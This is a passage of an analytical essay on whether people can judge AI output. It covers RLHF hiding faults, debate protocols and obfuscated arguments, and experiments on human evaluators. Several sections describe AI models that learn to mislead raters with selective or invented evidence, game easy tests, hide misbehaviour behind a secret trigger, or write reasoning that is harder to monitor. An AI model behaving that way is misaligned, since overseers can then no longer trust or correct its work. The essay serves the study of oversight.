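The lord could also test the powder. Wentworth accepts this but thinks it unwise, because the lord would be mixing explosives in his own backyard, using a recipe he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. That seems too pessimistic, since he could test a thimbleful with a long fuse at little risk. The example better fits claims that have no small, safe test, such as how a whole economy would respond to something nobody has tried.

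Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point using the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied a complete design for one and still not known why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics they had not discovered. They could have built it and felt the cold air, but Yudkowsky is worried about plans that people have to judge before carrying them out, because a bad one would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

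### Not knowing what to ask

People may also fail to think of the right question, even if they could understand any answer. In another of Wentworth's examples, a man asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for his house. The generator works as promised, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have answered yes. Other people later work this out, and anyone can then build a nuclear weapon in a garage.

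The model in this story is honest and competent, and its user would have understood the warning. Testing doesn't help him because the generator passes every test he thinks of. The University of Waterloo's *W13 Review*, a set of lecture slides on software checking, states the general rule: "You can only verify what you have specified."

Institutions can partly make up for this by asking many people. If each of 100 people has an independent 3% chance of thinking of the right question, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will. A citizens' assembly may do better than a small group of specialists, who are likely to overlook the same things.

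But the calculation assumes that somebody can think of the question. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some beyond human comprehension, "which means we'll never realize they're happening". If each person's chance of spotting such a loophole is zero, a bigger assembly won't spot it either.

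### Output trained to look good

The way people correct a system sometimes makes its remaining faults harder to see. Wentworth imagines a software executive who worries about the number of error messages on her dashboard. She pays developers extra for changes that reduce the number and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers soon stop making the software report its errors. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have the same trouble as before, and the product gets worse over time because the company no longer sees what needs fixing.

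Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI models, has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly. This favours good answers, but also bad answers whose faults the raters overlook, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose 1,000 answers contain 150 faults, of which reviewers can see 100. Training removes 90 of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones, so 60 remain. The model has improved, but reviewers now catch 17% of its faults (10 of 60), down from 67% (100 of 150). Training may also add hidden faults if reviewers prefer confident wrong answers to admissions of uncertainty.

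Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it makes problems less visible. This is too harsh a verdict on the whole method, since a model with 60 faults is better than one with 150, and he concedes that RLHF probably fixes some problems in the short term. But the harm from hidden faults depends on how much power the system has. Companies also reward employees for hiding problems, and Wentworth says this hasn't killed everyone because people with twentieth-century technology found it hard to wipe out humanity.

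Overseers can try to find what an answer hides by reading the reasoning that many models write out first. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning had become less monitorable, which makes this check less dependable.

### Goals that are hard to measure

A model can also learn to satisfy a measurement instead of a person. Wentworth takes this problem from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out different messages and see which ones work. But if the campaigner wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, it is much less clear what to count. Trial and error will make an AI steadily better at winning Bob's vote without making it any better at helping him decide. Christiano gives several such pairs:

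| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether an AI persuades someone | Whether it helps them find out what is true |
| How uncertain they feel | How much they know |
| How satisfied they say they are | Whether their life is good |
| How many crimes people report | How many crimes the police prevent |
| How rich they are on paper | How much they really control |

People can be unable to judge AI output even when they agree about values. Everyone in a town may want less crime and still be unable to tell whether a new system has reduced it.

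Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen, is an existing example. As *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* explains, such software learns from records of past arrests, which reflect police activity more than the amount of crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police patrol one twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there. The software will send two-thirds of the patrols to that district, and next year's arrests will again divide two to one, as it forecast. A city council that judges the software by its forecasts will find it perfectly accurate, and a longer review of the same records would only confirm this.

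People can sometimes find a better measure. Governments survey random samples of residents about crimes they have suffered, including crimes they didn't report to the police, and a council with such a survey could see that the two districts are alike. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while, but he thinks choosing good measures will eventually become too hard for people, who will have to judge their measures by trial and error as well. There may then never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Nobody knows how long the repairs will keep working.

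### Harm that appears only later

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people over decades. Wentworth argues that no laboratory test could have shown the full problem, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, so selling the petrol was in effect the test. He adds that effects such as lower intelligence or greater aggression are easier to overlook than deaths.

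Alice Hamilton, a physician who studied industrial poisons, was among those who warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s. But they could not measure how it would affect a whole population, which made their warnings easier for producers to dispute.

This case has elements of both loss of evaluability and speed mismatch. Waiting eventually produced a reliable verdict, so the accuracy ceiling was high enough if the waiting counts as time spent judging. But the evidence came from people breathing the fumes. If officials had spent the same decades deliberating while nobody used the petrol, they would have learned much less.

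An institution can reduce the problem by trying a new product in a small population first. If one town of 50,000 uses the product for 20 years, scientists may learn most of what they would learn from a country of 50 million, with a thousandth as many people at risk. But everyone else waits 20 years for a product that may be harmless, and a small trial can miss rare harms or harms that appear only when everyone uses the product.

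### Checks that take too long

In other cases people know what to look for and how to find it, but the check takes an enormous number of steps. What they gain from extra time then depends on how steeply the number of steps rises with the size $n$ of the problem. If a check takes $n^2$ steps, ten times the time allows a problem $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large. If it takes $2^n$ steps, then the largest problem that fits into ten times the time has size $m$, where

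$$2^m = 10 \cdot 2^n, \quad\text{so}\quad m = n + \log_2 10 \approx n + 3.3.$$

Someone who could check a problem of size 30 can now manage size 33.

| Steps needed for a check | With 10 times the time | With 1,000 times the time |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 10 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
| $n^2$ | 3.2 times as large | 32 times as large |
| $2^n$ | 3.3 added to $n$ | 10 added to $n$ |

Reviewing separate applications at a licensing office belongs in the top row, since twice as many applications take twice as long to review. The bottom row applies when problems can arise from combinations of parts. For example, a system with 20 on/off switches has about a million possible settings, and each new switch doubles that number.

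The University of Waterloo's slides include a short program with a section that runs only when a scrambled version of the input has one particular value, which testers are very unlikely to hit by chance. Suppose that an AI system misbehaves only when its input contains a secret code of 40 binary digits. A tester who tries a million codes a second could try them all in 13 days. In a century, the tester could try every code of 51 digits. But whoever hid the code could just as easily have made it 60 digits long, and trying every code would then take more than 36,000 years.

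Strictly speaking, this is still a speed mismatch, because the tester would eventually find the code. In practice, no extension a legislature could grant would be long enough. A programmer reading an ordinary program might notice the suspicious condition within a minute, but an AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read that way.

But if somebody reveals the code, a single test will confirm it. Some researchers therefore hope to have AI systems point out each other's faults. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The honest debater can point out an error in the false argument that the judge couldn't find alone.

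Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran trials of debate at OpenAI, described in 2020 how debate can fail. A dishonest debater can make an *obfuscated argument*, which has, say, 100 steps that each look plausible. At least one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody can locate an error will accept this one, while a judge who distrusts all long arguments will reject many that are correct.

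In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, states how likely each step is to be true. The prover must then pick a step whose estimate it disputes, and the debate continues about that step alone. For the obfuscated argument, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so the argument fails. The dishonest prover can't object, because it can't identify the false step.

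An estimator could use the same trick against a sound argument, though. At 99.9% for each step, the chance that all 100 are true rises to 90%, so a difference of less than one percentage point per step decides the outcome. The three researchers therefore assume that the claims under debate are stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent uses. The theorem is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well human judges would do. It also doesn't cover long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be true.

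### Is judging easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, based much of his optimism on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. He told 80,000 Hours that this holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. Leike (2022) explained his hopes for a strategy in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems and eventually do alignment research themselves. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave the example of a large program written by a language model. People are bad at finding all its bugs, but they can much more easily check a possible bug that another model points out.

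For example, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) explains that recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who is given the primes can check them in a split second. The check would work even if the primes came from an AI that was usually wrong.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that such examples are a biased sample. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that many of these solutions are hard to find. This amounts to saying that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is easier in general. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is trivial, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

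Several readers replied that a sensible customer would refuse any program whose behaviour was unclear and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. This works well when simpler versions exist. An airline can insist on software that engineers know how to check, but someone who wants a cure for a disease may have to accept a complicated one or go without.

Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is an adversary who looks for a program that seems clear but isn't. He thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because the author chooses one design, whereas the verifier has to rule out every attack. The reply was that an AI can help by finding security holes, which people can then confirm. One reader had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking but malicious programs, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once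 somebody pointed it out. This is encouraging, but people wrote those programs, and a more capable AI might hide things better.

Being able to confirm a flaw also doesn't mean being able to confirm that none remain. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 30 flaws in a program, then no more. Its users don't know whether the program is now safe or still has flaws the reviewer can't find. This may not matter much for catching fraud, because a fair chance of getting caught deters many people, but it matters a great deal if a single missed flaw could be disastrous.

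Theory supports each side on different points. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalizes and proves the common belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone has supplied. It also establishes limits on both tasks by proving a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result on what no general method can decide about programs.

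In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that he and Christiano differ mainly because Christiano thinks checking is generally easy. Wentworth looks at the keyboard, desk and refrigerator in his house and expects most of them to have serious faults that he could find only by researching them in depth. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that customers don't notice, and he expects unnoticed faults to remain in the same way in alignment research that people delegate to AI.

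Critics objected that this is the wrong comparison. Christiano has argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development, which can be true even when checking is hard. A refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample to this claim only if building a better one takes less effort than finding the faults.

The critics seem right about what Christiano meant, but Wentworth's question matters more for oversight. Suppose a piece of research takes 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 to check. Checking is ten times easier, but a regulator who can spare only 200 hours still can't do it. If nobody on the regulator's staff has the training to follow the research, no amount of time will be enough. So Leike and Christiano could be right about most tasks while overseers still fail at some of the important ones. Wentworth thinks delegating most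 alignment research to AI has a real chance of success, though he doesn't expect it to work in the usual case.

A reader of the same essay contrasted Wentworth's problem of choosing the refrigerator that best fits his own long-term values with some mathematical problems, such as counting all the solutions to a large logical formula. Anyone can describe a method that would count the solutions but take far too long, so a faster computer would help. Nobody can describe a method for choosing the refrigerator, and a faster computer would not help until someone worked out what "best" means.

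### Why the answer depends on the field

Whether people can judge an AI's work depends heavily on whether they can check it against something other than their own opinion, such as the result of a chess game. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that grandmasters could have graded the moves of chess programs quite reliably in 1970. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Today a grandmaster who plays against two programs might not know which is stronger, but people can find out by having the programs play each other.

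In formal mathematics, programs called proof checkers test every step of a proof written in a strict logical language. A reader can rely on the result without understanding how anyone found the proof. Many of the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 came with proofs of this kind. But someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

Software lies somewhere in between. Users can see whether a program does what they want today, but it is harder for them to tell whether it is secure. Programmers can use tools to prove that code meets a formal specification, but writing a complete specification can take as much work as writing the code.

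In medicine, the outcomes that would show whether an AI was right may come late or go unnoticed. Manheim describes an AI that detects cancers on scans before any doctor can. Researchers who compare its results with doctors' diagnoses will count these detections as errors, unless someone follows the patients for a year or more. He adds that if an AI recommended a drug that doctors considered harmful, they would reject it even if it was the best treatment, and could never find out that it was. So loss of evaluability can also make people refuse good advice. "Never" seems too strong, though, because a randomised trial can show that a drug works even when no doctor understands why, provided an ethics committee can be persuaded to allow it.

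Policy advice usually can't be checked with a game, a proof or a trial. Suppose an AI recommends a pension reform. The country can adopt it only once, the effects take decades, and a recession or a war in the meantime will make it hard to know what would have happened without it. People also disagree about what a good result would be. A government can test some policies in a few towns first and use models to forecast the costs of others, but the accuracy ceiling is still likely to be much lower than for a chess move or a formal proof. Parliaments and assemblies spend much of their time on such questions.

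### Fair procedures and opaque systems

An institution can still deliberate under these conditions. Its members can hear every side, vote fairly and revise their decision a year later, yet have no idea whether the assessment they were given is correct.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* traces misalignment to the objectives designers give a system, the information people have about what it does, and the choice of whose interests count. An assembly is well suited to deciding whose interests count, and can help set the objectives. But even if every citizen agreed on what a system should do, and the designers specified it perfectly, people might be unable to verify that the system was doing it.

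An assembly of 447 citizens might have to decide whether hospitals may use an AI system to choose which patients doctors see first. If each citizen could judge the system's safety independently and was right 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if none of them could examine the system and they all relied on one safety assessment with a 60% chance of being right, the majority would also be right only 60% of the time. A vote of 85% in favour would show that the assessment was convincing, but not that it was correct.

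If the organisers invite more experts, the citizens have to decide which ones to believe. Wentworth thinks this repeats the original problem, because people who know little about a field have trouble telling its good practitioners from its bad ones. Readers often notice bad mistakes in a newspaper article about their own profession, then trust the next article on another subject. An assembly can look for conflicts of interest, compare the experts' past predictions with what happened, and ask the experts to question each other. These methods help most when the experts have made similar judgements before and somebody has found out whether those judgements were right.

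Kolt foresees both failures in law if AI systems come to write and interpret it. They might produce new rules so fast that people can't know what the law is at a given time, or issue court opinions with reasoning that no human can follow. More time to study each opinion would not make its reasoning any clearer.

Citizens who know they can't check an assessment can still decide what to do about it. They can say how much risk they will accept and who should pay if something goes wrong, or refuse permission until somebody offers evidence they can check. They can also replace a question nobody can answer with an easier one, as Taiwan did when it made platforms verify who had placed an advertisement. But nobody has yet found an easier replacement for many questions, such as what a pension reform will do over 40 years.

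## What do experiments show about whether more time improves human judgement of AI output?

To test whether more time would make people's judgements accurate enough, researchers could show the same AI output to several similar groups, give some groups longer than others, and compare how often each group is right. If accuracy keeps rising with the time allowed, people were short of time. If it levels off below what the task requires, they need better knowledge or tools.

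The experiment needs several time limits, including long ones. In the earlier example, the first agency's accuracy rises from 73% after one week to 84% after two, and the second's rises from 65% to 73%. An experiment that ended there would show both agencies improving, but not that the second will never reach 90%. By day 30 they are at 93% and 79%, and over the following month they gain only two points and one point.

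It is hard to prove that accuracy levels off with more time, because a slow rise looks much like no rise in a small sample. Detecting an increase from 80% to 83% with reasonable reliability takes about 2,600 verdicts at each time limit. Scoring the verdicts also requires someone to know the right answers, which excludes the most worrying cases, where nobody can judge the output. Researchers work around this by choosing questions that some people can answer and giving them to people who can't.

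Few experiments vary how much time people have to judge AI output. Most of the best-known studies give everyone the same limit, so readers have to infer from other details whether more time would have helped. These studies also used AI models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of 2026.

### Ten seconds or twenty-five

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether people with longer to think are better at rejecting an AI's bad advice, though they varied the time only by seconds. Psychologists have found that people who see a suggested answer tend to start from it and adjust too little, which is called anchoring.

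In the first experiment, 47 people from an online marketplace for small tasks predicted whether a student would pass or fail a course. They saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. After practising on 15 students, they judged 36 more with an AI's prediction on the screen. Everyone completed blocks of questions with time limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, in random order.

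The researchers secretly reversed the AI's correct predictions for eight of the students. People rejected this false advice 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting it meant giving the right one. When the researchers left the AI's prediction unchanged, people disagreed with it about 10% of the time, however long they had.

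The size of the improvement is uncertain because each time limit covered only 94 verdicts on reversed predictions. The fitted line rises about 15 points between 10 and 25 seconds, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 27. Nobody had longer than 25 seconds, so the experiment can't show where accuracy would have levelled off.

A second experiment, with 479 people and 40 students, gave a less encouraging result. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student. Four other groups saw the AI's predictions and had 17.5 seconds on average, which the researchers divided up in different ways. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group. The groups differed more on students about whom the AI was both unsure and wrong:

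| Group | Time for these students | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, more time and a notice that the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Seven extra seconds made a difference of about one point. Telling people that the AI was unsure added six more points, and people who never saw its advice did another 18 points better. A little extra time could not undo the harm from bad advice, even though people could often judge these students correctly on their own.

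This result fits poorly with the first experiment. One possible reason is that the researchers reversed predictions only in cases where the student's record pointed to the right answer, which made the false advice easier to reject.

Some students were hard to judge even without the AI. For students the AI got confidently wrong, people working without it were right only 29.8% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. These students' records were presumably misleading, such as good marks for someone who failed anyway. More time won't help if the ten facts about a student don't contain the answer. This may also be why overall accuracy stayed near 61%, but testing that would require giving people minutes, not just seconds, to judge.

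### Answers trained to win approval

Wentworth worried that RLHF would teach a model to make the mistakes its raters overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

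Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic stand-ins. For the reading task, one stand-in imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and another imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

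| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row of the table, people did worse than chance after the models were trained. They caught 59% of the wrong answers before the training and only 35% afterwards.

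The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with selective or invented evidence that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed a test that people were likely to try.

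Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead of approval, their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from rewarding approval rather than from further training itself.

People were clearly pressed for time, which may explain results that at first look like a loss of evaluability. They used the full three minutes on the reading task. On the programming task, they spent an average of 558 of the 600 seconds judging the trained model's programs, slightly longer than they spent on the model's programs before training.

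People with more time can also do much better at the reading task. The questions came from QuALITY, a test in which each question was tried on some people who had only 45 seconds with the passage and on others who had no time limit. On the questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong, readers with no limit were right 89% of the time. Selecting those questions exaggerates the gap, because some of the hurried readers were unlucky. Still, the hurried readers mainly lacked time. Similarly, a programmer with an afternoon could write many more tests than the students did in ten minutes.

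So the study is mainly evidence of a speed mismatch, which RLHF made worse. RLHF may also have reduced how accurately people can judge with unlimited time, but the study didn't test this, because the readers with no time limit never saw the trained model's arguments. Someone who reads a persuasive false argument first might still believe it after reading the whole passage, much as people in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues stuck to bad advice.

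A follow-up could settle this by giving new groups 3, 10 or 30 minutes to judge the same answers. If people with 30 minutes judge the answers from before and after training equally well, the training only made judging slower. If a gap remains and has stopped shrinking with more time, the training also lowered the best accuracy people can reach.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of faulty answers in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. A detector that seems to help in one test may therefore fail on mistakes that arise by accident. The models were small even for 2024, and everyone who judged the programs had similar training, so the study can't show how experts would do.

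### Using a short deadline to imitate ignorance

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that limited human supervision can guide AI whose work is too plentiful or too difficult to check directly. These methods are hard to test on systems that surpass every human expert, because nobody could grade the results. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts check the answers only at the end.

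Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple experiment with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The MMLU set, made up of exam questions at school, university and professional level, had no time limit. The QuALITY set, based on stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, had a five-minute limit. Participants answered 100 questions alone and 100 others while chatting with an AI model. They could not search the web. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

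| | Exam questions, no time limit | Reading questions, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result of the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Estimate for experts or readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

The two columns correspond roughly to the two failures. Participants could spend as long as they liked on an exam question and were still wrong 43% of the time, presumably because most had never studied the subject. On the reading questions, they could have understood the story but didn't have time to finish it. So in half of the experiment, the researchers used a speed mismatch to stand in for missing knowledge.

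The model raised individual accuracy by 18 points on the exam questions and by 28 on the reading questions. When the researchers combined four people's votes, the gains were 12 and 36 points. This is weak evidence that AI help does more for people who lack time than for people who lack knowledge, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

How people used the model supports the same conclusion. On the reading questions, they asked it for a quotation and then searched the story for it, which takes seconds. The exam questions had no comparable text to search, so they restarted the conversation, asked again in different words, and looked for contradictions. A model that makes the same mistake every time will pass this check, and participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. Even when the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on only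 88% of the reading questions and 81% of the exam questions.

The experiment was small, with five people working on each task, and the researchers excluded one person from each set of results for doing too well alone. The person excluded from the reading results scored 89% within the five-minute limit. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating but thought this person was probably an unusually fast reader. If so, the limit barely affected this person, though it severely hampered the other four.

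Leaving out such people makes AI help look more useful than it would be for a typical group. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which nobody can show an official who oversees a real system. The exam questions had no time limit, but participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have given up before doing their best.

### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge couldn't read the story at all. Two people who could read it argued for different answers to a question, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The software marked each genuine quotation, so the debaters could leave evidence out but couldn't invent any. In a second arrangement, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half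 the time.

The 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, completed 413 sessions. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultations with a human adviser. The researchers estimated that even someone with access to the full story would be right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous.

There was no clock, but judges lost points for taking longer. Their score was

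$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. For a judge who gave the right answer 80%, one more round was worth its cost only if it raised that figure to about 83%.

The researchers chose this rule because a long enough debate would let the judge read the whole story. Debaters could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story in each round, so showing all of it would take 56 rounds. A judge who waited that long and became certain of the right answer would score about −2.8, compared with −1 for saying "fifty-fifty" at the start. In practice, debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, so these judges were short of time as well as information.

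More time would have prevented some of the judges' mistakes. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. But in 46% the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument (a debate could have several faults). Longer sessions also didn't always go with better verdicts. Consultations lasted four rounds on average, and dishonest human advisers still fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges chose when to stop, though, so they may have carried on longer when they were confused.

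Michael and colleagues also replaced the human debaters and advisers with GPT-4. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the consultations, so having an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 argued badly, repeated its quotations, and was especially poor at defending a wrong answer.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo draft 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges, kept the 21 who did best in a trial phase, and collected 953 verdicts in the final test. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

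Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words. The judges spent more than a thousand hours on the study, or at least nine minutes per verdict if those hours cover all 6,476 verdicts. Some judges could question the debaters between rounds, but they were no more accurate than judges who only read a finished transcript. In the debates, the most common cause of a mistaken verdict was a weak case from the honest side, often due to poorly chosen quotations.

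The judges' confidence also helped identify correct verdicts. Judges were at least 75% sure of 65% of their verdicts on finished debates, and 94% of those confident verdicts were right. An institution with little time could act on such verdicts and spend longer on the rest. This would work only where confidence tracks accuracy, and in the earlier study by Michael and colleagues, judges were overconfident when they felt most certain.

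### Is a hidden story like missing knowledge?

The hidden story represents whatever an AI system might know that its overseers don't. The comparison works in some ways, since a judge who can't see the story has to rely on debaters who may be lying, much as a regulator may have to rely on a company's AI to explain a chemical process. The stories are fiction, so the judge can't use general knowledge instead.

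But these judges would understand the story if they could read it, and a single quotation can be enough to settle the question. They would resemble Wentworth's medieval lord only if they read the entire story and still didn't understand it.

Khan and colleagues accept that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was being able to read the story, while future systems may also reason better. They add that without marked quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. Many public questions, such as whether a pension reform will work, have no text that debaters could quote to settle them. A debate over a 100-step argument with a hidden mistake, the problem Barnes and Christiano described, would also be much harder to judge than one about what a character in a story did.

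The researchers also kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed about the answer. They needed agreed answers to score the verdicts, but this meant that anyone who could see the text could achieve high accuracy. The debates are good evidence that a non-expert can find the right answer faster with help from opposing experts, but much weaker evidence about questions that the non-expert couldn't answer even with all the relevant information.

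The exam questions Bowman and colleagues used come closer to a real knowledge gap. An even closer test would be to give non-experts a full technical file, ask them to judge an AI's conclusion about it, and compare their accuracy after an hour, a day and a month, with and without debaters.

### Teaching people what the AI knows

The best evidence that people can learn from a system that surpasses them comes from chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, had found ideas that the best human players had missed, and whether those players could learn them.

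AlphaZero stores what it has learned as numbers in a neural network. The researchers searched these numbers for simple patterns that accompany a particular plan. They kept a pattern only if it carried information that appears in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if they could teach it to another AI program that didn't already know it. Then they picked chess positions to illustrate each pattern they kept.

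In one of these positions, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back so that its pieces can regroup on the other side, and this is the only plan that keeps its advantage. A strong player who saw the move without an explanation might well think it was a mistake.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, looked for the best move in chess positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves and were not just copying them.

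If that is right, the players' accuracy ceiling rose, as the medieval lord's would have if he had learned chemistry.

The experiment can't show how well this would work elsewhere. It had only four participants, who were probably among the easiest people in the world to teach because they could already work out an idea from a handful of examples. The researchers had also removed ideas that another program couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Chess programs can also play out a position to see which move wins, which makes it much easier to know that a lesson is worth learning.

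Finding AlphaZero's moves is also a different skill from overseeing AlphaZero. A grandmaster who has learned to agree with the program more often might be no better at noticing when it is wrong, and an overseer would need to do both. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from AlphaZero's ideas and how much from practice with unusual positions. A control group of grandmasters who studied the same positions for the same number of hours without seeing AlphaZero's moves would help separate the two.

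## What does slowing AI down repair, and what does it leave unrepaired?

The experiments gave people a few extra seconds or minutes for each answer, whereas slowing AI down would give institutions extra months or years. How much that helps depends on what slows down and why overseers were making mistakes.

### Three kinds of slowdown

Developers can improve their models more slowly, which lengthens the doubling time. They can keep improving them at the same rate but add a delay before AI systems' actions take effect. Or they can stop at a fixed level, so people keep using today's models and nobody builds stronger ones.

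Slower growth helps most with laws that arrive late. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to eight, the 40 months between the AI Act's entry into force and its high-risk duties contain five doublings instead of ten, so the growth factor $2^{T/D}$ falls from 1,024 to 32. It helps much less when institutions are already quick. Over the 130 days between Taiwan's assembly and its anti-fraud act, the same slowdown reduces the factor from 2.1 to 1.4.

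The effect on backlogs is harder to predict, because AI output depends on how many people use AI as well as on how good it is. The invented licensing office receives 130 applications a day and can check 100. If every AI company stopped building better models tomorrow, applicants would still have the current ones, and the backlog would still grow by 30 a day. A halt mainly makes it easier for the office to plan. If it hires enough officials to check 130 applications a day, a new model is less likely to raise the number to 200 before they finish training.

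Delays work best against mistakes that happen too fast for anyone to stop. In the earlier example, an employee needed eleven minutes to stop an agent that sent 6,000 false invoices in five. If the mail server held every message for 15 minutes, and the alarm could detect waiting messages, she would shut the agent down four minutes before the first invoice went out. But a delay doesn't increase the number of changes reviewers can check each day. If 310 changes arrive daily and reviewers can check 150, holding each change for two days still leaves more than half of them unread.

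| | Rules that arrive late | Review backlog | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in capability | Fall behind less | Grows more slowly if better models are driving it | Falls more slowly if better models are lowering it |
| Delay before actions take effect | No change | No change | No change |
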